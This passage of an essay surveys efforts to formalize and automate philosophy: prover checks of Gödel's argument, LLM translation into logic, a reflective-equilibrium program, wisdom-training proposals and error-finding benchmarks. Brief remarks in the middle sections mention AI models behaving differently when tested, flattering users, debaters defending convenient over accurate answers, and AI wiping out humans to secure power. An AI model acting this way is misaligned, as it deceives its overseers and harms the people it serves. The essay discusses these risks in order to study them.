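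The one-premise version is still valid in their original logic, but it is no easier to believe. Someone who thinks that nothing fits Anselm's description, even among merely conceivable things, should reject premise 3. She thinks that the thing described doesn't exist, and that nothing can be greater than it if there is no such thing. In effect, premise 3 now also includes the claim that premise 2 stated explicitly. Oppenheimer and Zalta eventually rejected the simplified argument themselves.

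### Gödel's axioms

In 1970 the logician Kurt Gödel asked his colleague Dana Scott to preserve some papers, including a sketch of another argument for God's existence. It starts from the idea of a *positive* property, which Gödel doesn't define. He calls a being God-like if it has every positive property. A manuscript from the same year contains these assumptions:

- Any combination of positive properties is positive.
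- Of any property and its opposite, exactly one is positive.
- A positive property is necessarily positive.
- Whatever a positive property necessarily implies is positive.
- Necessary existence is positive.

The last one depends on Gödel's definition of an *essence*, a property that necessarily implies all a thing's other properties. A thing has necessary existence if, for each of its essences, there must be something that has it.

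In *The Inconsistency in Gödel's Ontological Argument*, Christoph Benzmüller and Bruno Woltzenlogel Paleo report that a prover called Leo-II found the manuscript to be inconsistent in 2013. Gödel had left out, by mistake or by choice, the requirement that a thing must have its own essence. Nothing can be different from itself, so the property of being different from oneself implies every other property, because there can be no counterexamples. By Gödel's definition, it is therefore an essence of everything. A thing with necessary existence would then require something to be different from itself, which is impossible. So nothing can have necessary existence, and this property too implies every other property. But Gödel assumed that necessary existence is positive, which makes everything it implies positive, including pairs of opposites, and this contradicts his second assumption.

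Leo-II's refutation was hard to follow, and Benzmüller and Woltzenlogel Paleo took a long time to understand it and rebuild it in Isabelle. The philosopher Robert Adams had come close to the problem earlier, when he noticed that a property nothing can have would count as an essence and that undesirable conclusions would follow. Scott had avoided the problem by accident, because he thought it natural to add that a thing has its essence.

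*Notes on Gödel's and Scott's variants of the ontological argument* (Benzmüller and Scott, 2025) reports a check of the repaired argument in Isabelle. With Scott's extra clause, a model finder produced a world, containing one God-like being and nothing else, in which all the assumptions hold. The provers then confirmed that the necessary existence of a God-like being follows from these assumptions. They also showed that the proof needs only a fairly weak logic of necessity, but that it does need either Gödel's footnote extending the first assumption to any number of properties or Scott's shortcut of assuming that being God-like is positive.

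The repaired assumptions also imply that everything true is necessarily true, which logicians call *modal collapse*. If it rained in Vienna this morning, it could not have been dry. Benzmüller and Scott think Gödel probably wanted this. Someone who thinks the weather could have been different has to give up one of the assumptions or part of the logic, and the proof doesn't show which. One alternative, *A Simplified Variant of Gödel's Ontological Argument* (2022), avoids modal collapse and does without essences and necessary existence. It came out of experiments in simplifying the argument with a proof assistant, so the computer helped invent the new version as well as check it.

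The programs do not use the meaning of the word "positive." Benzmüller and Scott rewrote Gödel's assumptions for negative properties and derived the necessary existence of an evil being just as easily. This being's negative properties were the positive properties of Gödel's God, so only the label had changed. Under Gödel's own assumptions, though, no being can have all the negative properties.

*Gödel's and Scott's Variants of the Ontological Argument in Lean 4* (2026) repeats this kind of work in a different proof assistant. It lists the questions a prover can settle in this debate: which axioms the argument uses, whether they are consistent, and whether they lead to modal collapse. People still disagree about whose existence Gödel thought he had proved.

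### Translation by language models

Benzmüller and Scott concede that Isabelle takes a long time to learn. If language models could translate ordinary arguments into logic, far more people could use such tools. They could also apply the tools to ethics, as Leibniz hoped when he imagined a notation for reasoning about morals much as we do about geometry.

Here is an invented ethical argument:

1. Any system that detects damage and tries to avoid it feels pain.
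2. Anything that feels pain counts morally.
3. This warehouse robot detects damage and tries to avoid it.
4. So this robot counts morally.

If a model uses the same symbol for "feels pain" in both premises, a solver (a program that tests whether a set of formulas can all be true) will confirm that the argument is valid. But the writer may have meant a damage signal in the first premise and an unpleasant experience in the second. If the translation uses a different symbol for each meaning, the solver will find that the conclusion doesn't follow. Both results are correct, but someone still has to decide what the writer meant, and most of the philosophical disagreement about such robots is about that decision.

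*ReviewScore* (2025) tries to check meaning as well as validity, but it applies to criticisms in scientific peer reviews, not to philosophy. A language model restates a reviewer's argument as premises and a conclusion, then translates it into first-order logic. A solver tests whether the conclusion follows, and another model checks whether the restatement matches the original. *Argument Reconstruction as Supervision for Critical Thinking in LLMs* (2026) similarly has a model spell out an argument's implicit premises, formalize the argument, and write a short program that runs a solver to check it.

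Anyone can make an argument valid in such a system by adding the premise "if all this is true, then so is the conclusion". *ReviewScore* aims to make every argument valid, so its restatements often contain conditional premises like this one. These can be harmless when they state something obvious, but in a philosophical argument the missing premise is often the one that people dispute.

Estimates of how well models translate natural language into first-order logic vary widely. *Do LLMs Really Struggle at NL-FOL Translation?* (2025) compares two earlier studies of GPT-4, a model from 2023. One found an accuracy of about 52%, or 62% when the model was given some examples beforehand, while the other gave it a score of around 80%. The studies used different data and measures, and the paper attributes their disagreement to faults in their methods.

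A score can also mislead if another model awards it. *Advocate for Complete Benchmarks for Formal Reasoning with Formal/Informal Statements* (2025) reproduced an automatic procedure in which a language model judges whether a formal statement, put back into ordinary language, means the same as the original. The judge passed 97% of the translations, but people who checked them by hand found only 67% correct, so the judge had missed nearly all of the wrong ones.

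Newer models write better notation, but that solves only part of the problem. *Theory-Scale Auto-Formalization of Logic for Computer Science* (2026) tested several of them on formalizing a logic textbook. On one part of the test, every model's pass rate fell below 10%. When the models could work as agents and revise their attempts, the computer accepted more of their translations as well formed, but the number with the right meaning did not increase. The proof assistant's error messages apparently helped the models fix their syntax.

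None of these scores is for translating philosophical arguments. They are probably harder to translate than a textbook, where terms have fixed definitions and a checker can compare the translation with an agreed answer. For now, a model is most useful for drafting translations that its user can read. For example, the user could compare a valid translation of the robot argument with an invalid one to see which word to argue about.

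### Reflective equilibrium as a program

People have to choose the premises a theorem prover works from. Reflective equilibrium is supposed to guide that choice, but critics have complained that it is too vague to do so, and Timothy Williamson doubted that the various accounts of it share a workable core. Beisbart, Betz and Brun replied in *Making Reflective Equilibrium Precise* (2021) by turning it into a computer program.

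The program needs a fixed list of sentences about some topic, with their negations, and a fixed list of which sentences imply which. A person's *commitments* are the sentences she accepts. They can conflict, but she can't accept both a sentence and its negation. A *theory* is a consistent set of principles from the list of sentences, and its content is everything that follows from them.

Beisbart and colleagues leave the sentences in their examples blank. The ones below are invented, but the logical links between them are the same as in the paper. "Count" means "count morally", and the table is based on the assumption that lobsters and newborn babies can feel pain.

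| Sentence | Pain principle | Human principle | Starting view |
|---|---|---|---|
| All and only beings that can feel pain count (*pain principle*) | yes | no | – |
| All humans count, and no other animals do (*human principle*) | no | yes | yes |
| A digital mind in pain would count | yes | – | yes |
| Lobsters count | yes | no | yes |
| Newborn babies count | yes | yes | yes |
| Patients who can never feel anything again count | no | yes | – |
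| Patients count even if nobody can tell whether they feel pain | – | yes | – |

The person starts with a contradiction, since she accepts the human principle and also thinks that lobsters count. The program scores every combination of commitments and theory by a formula, the *achievement function*:

*Z* = 0.35*A* + 0.55*S* + 0.10*F*

*A*, or *account*, measures how well the theory fits her commitments. *S*, or *systematicity*, rewards theories that get a lot of content from few principles. *F*, or *faithfulness*, measures how much of her starting view she has kept. Each is 1 − *x*², where *x* is a kind of shortfall:

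- For account, *x* is the number of penalty points divided by seven, the number of sentences. A commitment that the theory contradicts or doesn't imply costs one point. A sentence that the theory implies but on which she has no view costs 0.3.
- For systematicity, *x* is the number of principles minus one, divided by the number of sentences in the theory's content. A theory with a single principle therefore scores 1.
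- For faithfulness, *x* is the number of starting commitments that she has dropped or reversed, divided by seven.

The program first holds her commitments fixed and looks for the best theory. The pain principle contradicts one commitment and implies two sentences on which she has no view, so it gets 1.6 penalty points. Its account score is 1 − (1.6 ÷ 7)² ≈ 0.948, and its total is 0.35 × 0.948 + 0.55 + 0.10 ≈ 0.982. The human principle gets 2.9 penalty points and a total of about 0.940. No other theory scores higher than the pain principle, so the program adopts it.

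Then the program holds the theory fixed and looks for the best commitments. If she rejects the human principle and accepts everything the pain principle implies, account rises to 1 and faithfulness drops to about 0.980, for a total of 0.998. If she accepts the same implications but keeps the human principle, the total is only 0.993. So she rejects the human principle, which removes the contradiction. Another round changes nothing, and the program stops.

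If we swap two of the weights, so that account counts for 0.10 and faithfulness for 0.35, the program still chooses the pain principle, but keeping the human principle now scores 0.998 and rejecting it scores 0.993. She therefore keeps both principles, and the program stops with the contradiction unresolved. Beisbart and colleagues found that a range of values around the original weights gives the same results as the original weights do. But philosophers have complained that reflective equilibrium is too conservative, and in this model, whether it is depends on the weights.

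A different starting view can lead to a tie. Suppose someone accepts neither principle but thinks that digital minds in pain, lobsters, newborns and both kinds of patients all count. She then has two equally good final states: she can adopt the pain principle and decide that patients who can never feel anything again don't count, or adopt the human principle and decide that lobsters don't count. The program breaks ties at random, so she could end up with either view.

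The mathematics guarantees that no step lowers the score and that the process always ends, but not that it ends at the highest possible score. Of 500 runs from random starting views, 95% reached the highest possible score. In three quarters of those, the final theory implied all of the person's commitments and nothing else, which Beisbart and colleagues call a full equilibrium. With random weights, the figures were 88% and 65%. These results show that the procedure is fairly good at finding what the formula rewards, but not whether the views it finds are more likely to be true.

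Later simulations make it harder to say how well the method works in general. In *Assessing a Formal Model of Reflective Equilibrium*, Freivogel and Cacean (2024) ran the original model and three variants with many settings. The results depended so much on the number of sentences, the weights and other details that Freivogel and Cacean could not conclude which version performs best in general. They advise choosing a version to suit the context.

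Somebody therefore has to choose the weights, and Beisbart and colleagues mention several ways to do so. Philosophers could look for weights that give the results they expect, but then they would be using their judgement about the answers to design a method meant to improve that judgement. The right weights might also vary from topic to topic. Or each person could choose her own, though the method would then give her little specific advice. A developer who built such a formula into an AI would be settling some of its moral conclusions in advance, perhaps without knowing which ones.

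The model also leaves out much of the work that philosophers find difficult. Someone must write the list of sentences and work out what implies what, so every problem of translation comes back. The list never changes, so the person in the example can't invent a third principle that treats lobsters and patients differently. She also can't be surer about newborn babies than about digital minds, because every commitment has the same weight. Beisbart and colleagues say they could easily add different weights, but someone would also have to choose those.

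Agreement between people is even harder to reach. In *Convergence and Shared Reflective Equilibrium*, Baumgaertner and Lassiter (2023) built a separate model of a whole community. The model guaranteed that every member would reach an equilibrium and put many constraints on how they deliberated, yet the community seldom settled on a small number of shared views. This is discouraging for Dai's hope that a good enough account of reflection would bring everyone to the same values. The model leaves out the facts people learn and the experiences they have, which might bring them closer together or drive them further apart.

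## The case for starting with small, measurable problems

Beisbart and colleagues had to write out every sentence and every logical link before their program could run. Language models have learned much of this from human writing, so researchers can give them a philosophical problem in ordinary words and see how they respond. Carlsmith thinks people can make real progress now by training and studying such models. Others have proposed projects small enough for one person to start, and a few researchers have built scored tests.

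### Carlsmith's seven methods

Carlsmith ends his essay with a list of seven methods. He describes each of them briefly, so the sample projects here are invented.

The most obvious method is to collect excellent examples of human philosophy and train models on them. Most academic papers contain broad theoretical arguments, but Carlsmith is more interested in people who have to extend a concept to a new case in the middle of a task. A project could ask hospice nurses and hostage negotiators to describe occasions when they weren't sure whether they were persuading or manipulating someone, and explain how they decided. Manipulation would be a good first subject, because researchers will rely on advanced AIs for safety work and those AIs will probably be able to manipulate them.

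Developers can also train the skills that philosophy draws on, such as logic, legal analysis, forecasting and sensitivity to language. Carlsmith suggests that much of philosophy may be clear reasoning combined with habits that have worked in fields with right answers, such as preferring simple theories. To test this, researchers could train a model on thousands of forecasts with known outcomes and check whether it also becomes less overconfident about claims that divide philosophers.

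People can sometimes recognize a good argument that they couldn't have come up with, so a third method uses the best human evaluators. A team might pay philosophers to choose the better of two objections to the same paper, thousands of times, and train a model to predict their choices. Nobody knows how much better philosophers are at judging arguments than at producing them.

For work that even the best evaluators can't judge unaided, Carlsmith turns to *scalable oversight*, meaning methods that use AI to help people judge it. For example, one AI could point out faults in another's argument. *FindTheFlaws* (Recchia, Mangat and colleagues, 2025) describes a 2022 experiment in which people who saw a model's criticisms of a summary found about 50% more flaws than they did without help. Two AIs could also debate in front of a human judge. But Recchia and colleagues warn that a debater may choose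 the answer that is easier to defend over the more accurate one, especially if it recognizes patterns better than it can explain them. This could be a serious problem in philosophy, where an AI might correctly sense that the woman with the stopped clock doesn't know the time, yet find it easier to defend the definition under which she does.

Carlsmith also wants researchers to study how a model's philosophical reasoning generalizes beyond the cases it learned from. They could let a model reflect on its principles, and perhaps modify itself in a secure setting, to see what principles it ends up with. One experiment might start 100 copies of a model with the same commitment to honesty, give each a different series of hard cases, and count how many still refused to deceive their users. This would be a fairly direct test of an AI's disposition, which Carlsmith considers the main difficulty. However,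 a model might behave differently if it realized it was being tested.

Transparency tools let people examine how a model reaches its conclusions, so a researcher could use them to test whether its verdict on an argument depends on what the user hopes to hear. Finally, Carlsmith would have AIs help with all the other methods, for example by writing thousands of variations on a test case for philosophers to check.

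He admits that these are mostly general methods for conceptual research. Several of them work only if somebody can already tell good philosophy from bad, and he doesn't say how to start if philosophers disagree about that.

### Training wise advisers

Chris Leong's *An Overview of "Obvious" Approaches to Training Wise AI Advisors*, which won a prize in the same 2024 competition as Ruthenis's essay, compared several ways of using human examples. Leong favours imitation, in which a developer picks people it considers wise and trains a separate model to predict what each would say. Users could then consult several models or let them discuss a problem with one another.

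This approach is attractive partly because people can check its results. If the adviser is alive, the developer can ask her the questions on which the model's predictions are least certain, and can also ask her to reconsider views that seem to conflict. If she is dead, the developer can keep some of her writings out of the training data and test how well the model predicts them. Checking whether a particular person would have given some advice can be much quicker than finding out whether the advice is wise, which may take years of experience.

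Leong also likes that imitation keeps a person's outlook whole. Warren Buffett may give wise advice about getting rich, and the Dalai Lama about spiritual growth, but combining their principles could produce a foolish plan.

Even a perfect imitation repeats the original person's mistakes. If a wise woman is wrong about whether digital minds can suffer, her model will be wrong in the same way, and the developer will still record the prediction as accurate. Choosing whom to imitate is also subjective, though Leong replies that other approaches are subjective in the same way, but less visibly. He thinks users will be less likely to trust imitations blindly because they will see the advisers disagree. He also worries about getting enough good data, since the wisest people may refuse to take part.

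He considers three alternatives:

- A developer could reward a model directly for answers that people rate as wise. This is the standard way to train AI, but people disagree about what is wise, and a model may pick up its user's opinions from the wording of a question and flatter him.
- Researchers could first work out what wisdom is and then build an AI on those principles. This is close to Dai's white-box route. Leong doubts that fifty years would be enough, because he expects researchers to go through several frameworks, each of which would reveal large blind spots in the one before.
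- A model could choose relevant sayings from a fixed collection. This limits how much harm the model can do, but also how much it can help.

Leong calls his ratings of these approaches "hot-takes". In AI Impacts' account of the competition, the judge Linh Chi Nguyen found his comparison of the approaches more useful than his case for imitation, which didn't convince her. Leong has since become interested in a wider range of approaches, and now thinks people should work on theory and practice at the same time, because those who do only theory can easily miss a practical problem that decides whether a project works.

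David Manley, another judge, raised a more general doubt while discussing a different entry. People often associate wisdom with deep insights that the wise person can't explain, and Manley asked whether anyone should want AIs whose insights people trust without being able to follow the reasoning. Imitating a sage could produce such an AI. If the AI instead imitated a philosopher who explains each step, users would at least have something to check.

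In *Some Preliminary Notes on the Promise of a Wisdom Explosion*, Leong goes further. In an *intelligence explosion*, AI systems keep making themselves more capable, with each improvement helping with the next. Leong suggests that people consider aiming for the same process with wisdom. An intelligence explosion is usually pictured inside one AI, but he prefers a wisdom explosion in a group of organizations where people and AIs make one another wiser.

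Leong thinks the process could sustain itself because a wiser person is better at telling whose advice to take and which assumptions to question. He also expects it to be safer than an intelligence explosion, because reckless groups are less likely to value wisdom and would find it harder to start the process, and a group that succeeded might realize how foolish it had been. The models might not need to be very powerful, since many wise people don't have exceptional intellects. He acknowledges that OpenAI's o1, a 2024 model that reasons at length before it answers, made it less likely that weaker models would be enough.

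Leong concedes that his definition is vague and that developers can train intelligence on problems with known solutions, whereas training wisdom takes more care. This is probably the proposal's biggest weakness, because at each step the group has to tell whether it has become wiser or merely more confident, and if it starts with a bad assumption, it may choose advisers who share it. Leong thinks the idea would be worth investigating even if it turned out to be incoherent, because following a natural question to its end can reveal assumptions people didn't know they had. That is a good reason to write an essay about it, but a developer would need some way to measure progress before trying to build anything.

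### Datasets of errors

Gabriel Recchia, first author of *FindTheFlaws*, proposed something easier to measure in another prize-winning essay, *Should we just be building more datasets?* He begins with the common lesson from the history of AI that general methods with a lot of computing power eventually beat hand-made solutions to particular problems. He replies that for most tasks, a general method combined with some specialized work does better than the general method alone, at least for a while. The chess computer Deep Blue, for example, combined massive search with a lot of knowledge from human experts.

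He expects extra examples to help most when a subject is complicated relative to what the model has already read about it, but small enough for experts to cover. Designing hypotheses about one region of the brain might qualify. Philosophy as a whole probably doesn't, so Recchia looks for narrower skills that would help an AI avoid large errors in any subject. He suggests four:

- finding false statements;
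- finding arguments that mislead without saying anything false, for example by leaving out inconvenient facts;
- recognizing that errors have built up somewhere in a long argument, even if one can't say where;
- noticing the harmful side effects of a plan.

His example of the last skill is a business plan to buy a certain amount of a rare mineral. It looks reasonable until someone notices that the amount is almost the whole world supply and that some cancer treatments depend on the mineral.

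The third skill is especially relevant to philosophy, where each step of a long argument can look fine even when the argument is wrong. Recchia illustrates it with algebra. Suppose someone solves 3*x* + 5 = 20 and gets *x* = 6. Putting 6 back into the equation gives 23, so there must be a mistake, though this doesn't show where. Philosophers do something similar when they reject an argument because its conclusion is absurd. But everyone agrees that 23 isn't 20, while one philosopher may accept a conclusion that another finds absurd.

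Recchia wants to know whether these skills carry over from one subject to another. A researcher could test this by training a model on errors from several subjects and testing it on a subject left out of the training. He thinks a model might become very good at finding errors in mathematics and logic but remain poor at it in philosophy or economics. People would need to know whether this happens before relying on models to criticize their own work in those fields.

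He also worries about making models more dangerous. He thinks that if a little extra training brings out an ability, a significant part of the risk was already there. But a dataset about accumulated errors might greatly improve a model's general planning, which would be a new ability. Nguyen had a similar concern about another competition entry, on improving deduction in language models. She guessed that success would advance dangerous capabilities too much to be justified by the benefit to philosophy.

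### What FindTheFlaws measured

In *FindTheFlaws*, Recchia and three colleagues try to build datasets of this kind. They made five, none of which covers philosophy. Two contain mathematics and science problems (95 and 191), one has 319 medical questions, one has 648 programming problems, and the fifth has 452 arguments about law, surgery and Lojban, a constructed language based on formal logic. Experts checked the solutions and arguments, and the datasets record what is wrong with most of the flawed ones.

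Recchia and colleagues set two tasks: say whether a piece of reasoning is sound, and if it isn't, name the error. The second proved harder even for human experts, whose answers the team compared with the recorded errors:

| Material | Correctly judged sound or flawed | Named the recorded error |
|---|---|---|
| Medical answers (one clinician per answer) | 58% | 34% |
| Sentences about law (one lawyer) | 90% | 59% |
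| Sentences about surgery (majority of three clinicians) | 91% | 85% |
| Sentences about Lojban (one expert) | 92% | 87% |
| Arguments about computer programs (programmers) | 92% | 60% |

Some of the mismatches may reflect different ways of describing a problem, or different opinions about which problem matters most. A Claude model decided whether two descriptions matched, and it may have made mistakes.

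The team also tested five AI models from 2024 and early 2025, whose scores are now out of date. GPT-4o was about as good as the strongest of them at telling sound solutions to the harder science problems from flawed ones, but clearly worse at finding the first error. The best models equalled or beat the human experts on several datasets, and Lojban was the only one on which every model fell well short. Newer models would probably do better, but the difference between judging a solution and finding its first error still matters when designing a test in philosophy. A test that requires only a verdict could give a high score to a model that can't identify what is wrong.

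In one group of arguments about programs, the verdict was right but the reasons were bad. Human programmers named the recorded fault in only 26% of 314 such cases, though Recchia and colleagues suspect that some of the cases were ambiguous. Bad arguments for true conclusions are also common in philosophy, and they are hard to catch because a reader who accepts the conclusion has less reason to look for a fault.

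Two other details suggest how difficult a philosophical version would be. Clinicians spent a median of 29 minutes on each medical question, even though they could use the internet and see the AI's answer. For the last 170 questions, the team told them that the AI did badly on questions of this type. One clinician then agreed with the AI less often (58% of the time, down from 69%) and with the official answers more often (58%, up from 46%). This is weak evidence, because the other clinicians' agreement hardly changed and the later questions may have differed from the earlier ones. Still, philosophers who grade an AI's arguments could also be swayed by how convincing the arguments sound.

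The reviewers of the 452 arguments often disagreed with one another as well. For 890 of the 4,843 sentences (18%), only one reviewer objected, and Recchia and colleagues left these sentences out of the scoring. That is reasonable in surgery, where most sentences remain, but in philosophy the same rule might remove the questions that people most want an AI to answer.

### Testing models on Newcomb-like problems

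Caspar Oesterheld and colleagues handled disagreement differently in a 2024 dataset of questions about Newcomb-like problems. In Newcomb's problem, a predictor has filled a closed box only if it expected the player not to take the open one. A Newcomb-like problem also arises when an AI deals with a close copy of itself, since each copy's choice is evidence of what the other will do. Deals between AI systems may often have this structure.

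The dataset separates questions with an uncontroversial answer from questions on which decision theorists disagree. An invented example of the first kind is how accurate the predictor has to be for people who take only the closed box to win more on average than people who take both. If the predictor is right with probability *p*, people who take only the closed box win an average of $1,000,000 × *p*, and people who take both win an average of $1,000 + $1,000,000 × (1 − *p*). The first amount is larger whenever *p* is above 0.5005, which one-boxers and two-boxers can both accept. Whether to take one box or two is a question of the second kind. A model's answer to it shows the model's attitude and doesn't have to be marked right or wrong.

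Oesterheld and colleagues found that models with better scores on the first kind of question tended to favour *evidential decision theory*, which recommends the action that would be the best news about the outcome. In Newcomb's problem, this means taking only the closed box. The result, which Dai might welcome, is weak evidence that this choice is right, because the stronger models may have learned from different texts or been trained differently. Developers have also since replaced the models in the study.

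The design could work for other subjects. A dataset on population ethics could include questions about what totalism and critical-level theories imply about two populations, and separate questions about which population is better. A good score on the first set would show that a model understands the theories well enough to apply them, but not that it can choose between them. A model that fails the first set probably shouldn't give advice on which population is better.

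### Four problems to begin with

A researcher can choose among several small problems to test philosophical competence more directly. They differ in what she can score and how a poor reasoner could pass.

| Problem | What she can score | How a poor reasoner could pass |
|---|---|---|
| Find the flaw in an argument | Whether the model names a fault that experts agree on | It has read the correction |
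| Stay consistent across equivalent cases | Whether its verdict survives changes that shouldn't matter | It gives the same verdict in every case |
| Notice a confused question | Whether it separates confused questions from clear ones and explains the confusion | It remembers famous examples |
| Rediscover a past advance using only earlier texts | Whether it produces the idea | The instructions give the idea away |

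To test whether a model can find flaws in arguments, a researcher could collect published arguments whose authors later admitted a mistake, as Oppenheimer and Zalta did with their simplified version of Anselm's argument. Critics and authors would then agree on the right answer. She would have to use corrections published after the model's training ended, or rewrite old errors so that the model can't recognize them. A model that did well could help philosophers check their drafts, and would have some of the skill that reviewers need. But the test leaves out most lasting disputes in philosophy, because they are about whether to accept a premise, and experts don't agree on the answer.

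Consistency is the easiest property to test, because the researcher doesn't need to know the right answer. She might ask whether it is wrong to boil a lobster alive for a slightly better dinner, then change the cook's name or the order of the options and check that the model gives the same answer. She should also include changes that do matter, such as replacing the lobster with a mushroom, so that a model can't pass by condemning everything. Success would show that the model responds to the features of a case and not to its wording, which is useful if thousands of people will ask it similar questions. But a consistently cruel model could also pass. The researcher also has to decide which cases are equivalent, which can itself be a philosophical question. For example, people would disagree about whether to treat a lobster and a robot with the same damage signals alike.

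Noticing confusion is closer to what Dai thinks machine-learning systems lack. "What time is it on the sun?" sounds ordinary but is confused, because clock time depends on places on the Earth. "How long does sunlight take to reach the Earth?" is also about the sun, and it is clear. The researcher could mix questions of both kinds and ask the model to explain what is wrong with the confused ones. She would need new examples, including clear questions that sound strange, so that the model couldn't do well by rejecting anything unusual. A good score would suggest that the model can notice when a question rests on a false assumption. It would be much weaker evidence about questions whose meaning philosophers dispute, because they would disagree about the correct answers. Lukas Gloor, for example, would write a different answer key from a philosopher who believes in objective reasons for action.

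Rediscovery is the most ambitious of the four. In 1963 the philosopher Edmund Gettier published cases like the stopped clock as counterexamples to the definition of knowledge as justified true belief. A team could train a model only on texts from before 1963 and see whether it finds the problem. This would test whether an AI can propose new ideas, the part of philosophy for which Dai thought there was too little training data.

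The test is hard to run fairly. In 1948 Bertrand Russell described a man looking at a stopped clock, so the earlier texts already contain a suitable case, and the model would have to see why it mattered. If the researchers ask whether knowledge is justified true belief, they have done part of the work for it. If they ask for any advance in the theory of knowledge, they may get thousands of suggestions, and someone who knows about Gettier will be tempted to read his idea into a vague suggestion. A model might also score zero for proposing a better idea that no human has thought of. The researchers could reduce these problems by limiting the number of attempts and having the model rank its own suggestions before anyone compares them with history.

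If the model ranked Gettier's problem near the top, that would be strong evidence that it can both find objections and pick out the important ones. A single success could still be luck, so the team would want to repeat the test with other advances. The team would also have to rely on later philosophers' opinion of what counts as an advance, and those philosophers may have been wrong, since the field has little feedback.

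## The case for building AI tools that help people reason

An AI that rediscovered the Gettier problem could still be wrong about digital minds, and people would have to decide how much to trust it. Some researchers would therefore put more effort into AI tools that improve people's own judgement. They hope better-informed people will make fewer irreversible mistakes and be better able to handle philosophical questions later.

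### Wise thinking and clever thinking

In 2024, Owen Cotton-Barratt gave a rationale for this kind of work in *Essay competition on the Automation of Wisdom and Philosophy*, his announcement of the competition in which Ruthenis, Leong and Recchia later won prizes. He argues that people choose better when they understand an issue and have wise advice, and that advanced AI will put them in unfamiliar, high-stakes situations. He thinks that at some point their choices will probably depend on how far people have automated good thinking about new situations, and on how reliable and widespread that automation is.

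He uses "wisdom" to mean roughly thinking or planning that is good at avoiding large-scale errors. A plan can be smart but unwise if each step follows cleverly from the last but the planner forgets the plan's purpose. For example, a charity might build an app to make old people less lonely, discover that notifications increase use, and end up with users who stay at home answering them. Wisdom also includes noticing when an old way of describing a situation contains a bad assumption. He uses "philosophy" to mean trying to answer questions by thinking them through when nobody can observe the answers. He isn't sure whether wisdom and philosophy are one topic or two.

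Cotton-Barratt hopes that progress here would prevent mistakes by people and by AI systems:

| | Unwise actions | Philosophical errors |
|---|---|---|
| People | Doing something they predictably regret | Making key decisions about AI rights with a poor understanding of consciousness |
| AI systems | Wiping out humans to secure power, then wishing on reflection that they hadn't | Misjudging whether to bargain with distant agents they can predict but never contact |

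Tools for human reasoning mainly address the mistakes in the top row. People may never find out that they were wrong about consciousness, whereas with the unwise actions they at least find out afterwards that something went wrong.

Cotton-Barratt accepts that automating wisdom may simply be a way of making AI more capable. But an AI's wisdom could fall behind its general ability, and he worries that people may be able to automate smart actions before they can automate wise ones. Wiser AI wouldn't necessarily be safer, though, since a wiser AI with bad goals would make fewer mistakes in pursuing them.

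In *Project ideas*, Lukas Finnveden applies the point about order to the idea of leaving hard policy questions to future AI. He considers AI's future help one of the best arguments against working on these questions today, but it's unclear whether that help will arrive before the AI capabilities that cause the problems. Suppose companies will be able to make millions of digital minds in 2031, but AI won't give people useful help with the minds' moral status until 2032. Bringing that help forward by 18 months would give it to people before they need it.

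In Forethought's *AI Tools for Existential Security* (2025), Lizka Vaintrob and Cotton-Barratt expect companies to build the most profitable AI applications quickly anyway, so extra effort might speed these up by only a few weeks or months. It might speed up applications with less commercial appeal by many months or even years. They include AI for philosophy among the promising applications, either to help people with moral reflection or to tackle philosophical questions directly. They also point out that a group can often build a helpful tool on its own, while delaying a dangerous one may require wide agreement.

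Vaintrob and Cotton-Barratt suggest that around 30% of people working on existential risk should focus on such applications now. This figure is a judgement rather than a calculation, and it also covers tools for negotiation, computer security and detecting pandemics. Forethought discloses that the Future of Life Foundation, which funds work on such tools, supported Cotton-Barratt's part in the paper.

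### The Future of Life Foundation's fellowship

In *Fellowship on AI for Human Reasoning*, the foundation, known as FLF, announced a 12-week programme for people who wanted to build such tools. It feared that rapid change would disorient leaders, and that they would misunderstand their situation or fail to coordinate. It thought that people with the right tools could keep track of events, make decisions they would stand behind, and act together. FLF believed this "could be decisive in averting existential risk".

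The fellowship ran from 14 July to 3 October 2025. FLF offered each fellow a stipend of $25,000 to $50,000, a place in a shared office in the San Francisco Bay Area, and guidance from experts in related fields. FLF advertised the fellowship worldwide to professionals, entrepreneurs and people early in their careers.

FLF described the programme as something between a research fellowship and a startup incubator. Fellows would discuss possible applications, then write roadmaps and build prototypes. At the end they would present their work to potential funders, including FLF, which was willing to keep supporting some of them or help them start an organisation.

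FLF's aims were much broader than philosophy, and a fellow could meet them by building a tool for negotiation or for following the news. Twelve weeks is enough time to build a prototype, but not much to find out whether it improves anyone's reasoning.

### How the tools would work

Forethought's *Design sketches for a more sensible world* (2026) describes 19 possible tools. Some would flag persuasive but misleading sentences or show how reliable a speaker has been on a topic. Provenance tracing would show where a claim came from and how well the evidence supports it.

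Ben Goldhaber's *A Knowledge Commons for the 21st Century* explains how people might build the foundations for such tools. A system would first record who produced each observation or document and where it came from. For an unimportant claim, somebody's word may be enough. For a more important one, users might want an author who has staked their reputation on it, or even a cryptographic guarantee. *A Full Epistemic Stack*, a version of the same proposal, adds a layer that organises the material into claims and evidence, and another that assesses them.

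An official who has to decide whether farms must stun shrimp before killing them might read in a newspaper that most biologists believe shrimp feel pain. An AI tool could trace the claim from the newspaper to a campaign leaflet, and from there to a survey that asked biologists only whether shrimp react to injury. The official could then see that the leaflet changed "react to injury" to "feel pain". She should be able to open each source herself, because AI systems misread things too, and small errors add up along a chain of sources as they do in a long argument.

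An *argument map* would show her how the claims fit together. She would put the conclusion at the top and the reasons for it underneath, then attach each objection to the claim it disputes. "Farms should stun shrimp" might depend on the claims that shrimp can suffer and that stunning would spare them some suffering. A study of stunning equipment supports only the second claim, so the map would still show a gap under the first, however good the study is.

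The official might also want a *deep briefing*, which Forethought's *Design Sketches* (2026) compares to the work of an expert chief of staff. The AI would:

1. ask her what she has to decide and what matters to her, and read any emails or files she makes available;
2. look for similar decisions in the past, and work out who cares about this one and how much power they have;
3. suggest options and look for their weak points;
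4. write a short brief that sets out the trade-offs and marks how confident it is about each point.

The official could then expand any part of the brief or rerun the analysis with different assumptions. Rerunning it could be very useful for philosophical questions, because she may be able to make a decision without settling them. For example, if stunning also improves the meat enough to pay for itself, she may find that she should require it whether or not shrimp can suffer.

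In *reflection scaffolding*, the AI acts more like a coach. It lets the user do most of the talking, asks occasional questions, and pushes back when something seems wrong. It also helps her separate what she wants from what she thinks she should want.

For groups, Forethought proposes *fast facilitation*, an AI tool that would quickly identify the main points of agreement and disagreement and help members find a decision they can all live with. Members of an ethics committee, for example, might each answer a question privately, so that nobody simply follows the chair. The AI would then group the answers, show members the strongest reason on each side, and draft a proposal for them to amend. The resulting decision could still be wrong, but it may be easier to revise than one that half the committee resents.

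### Evidence of better reasoning

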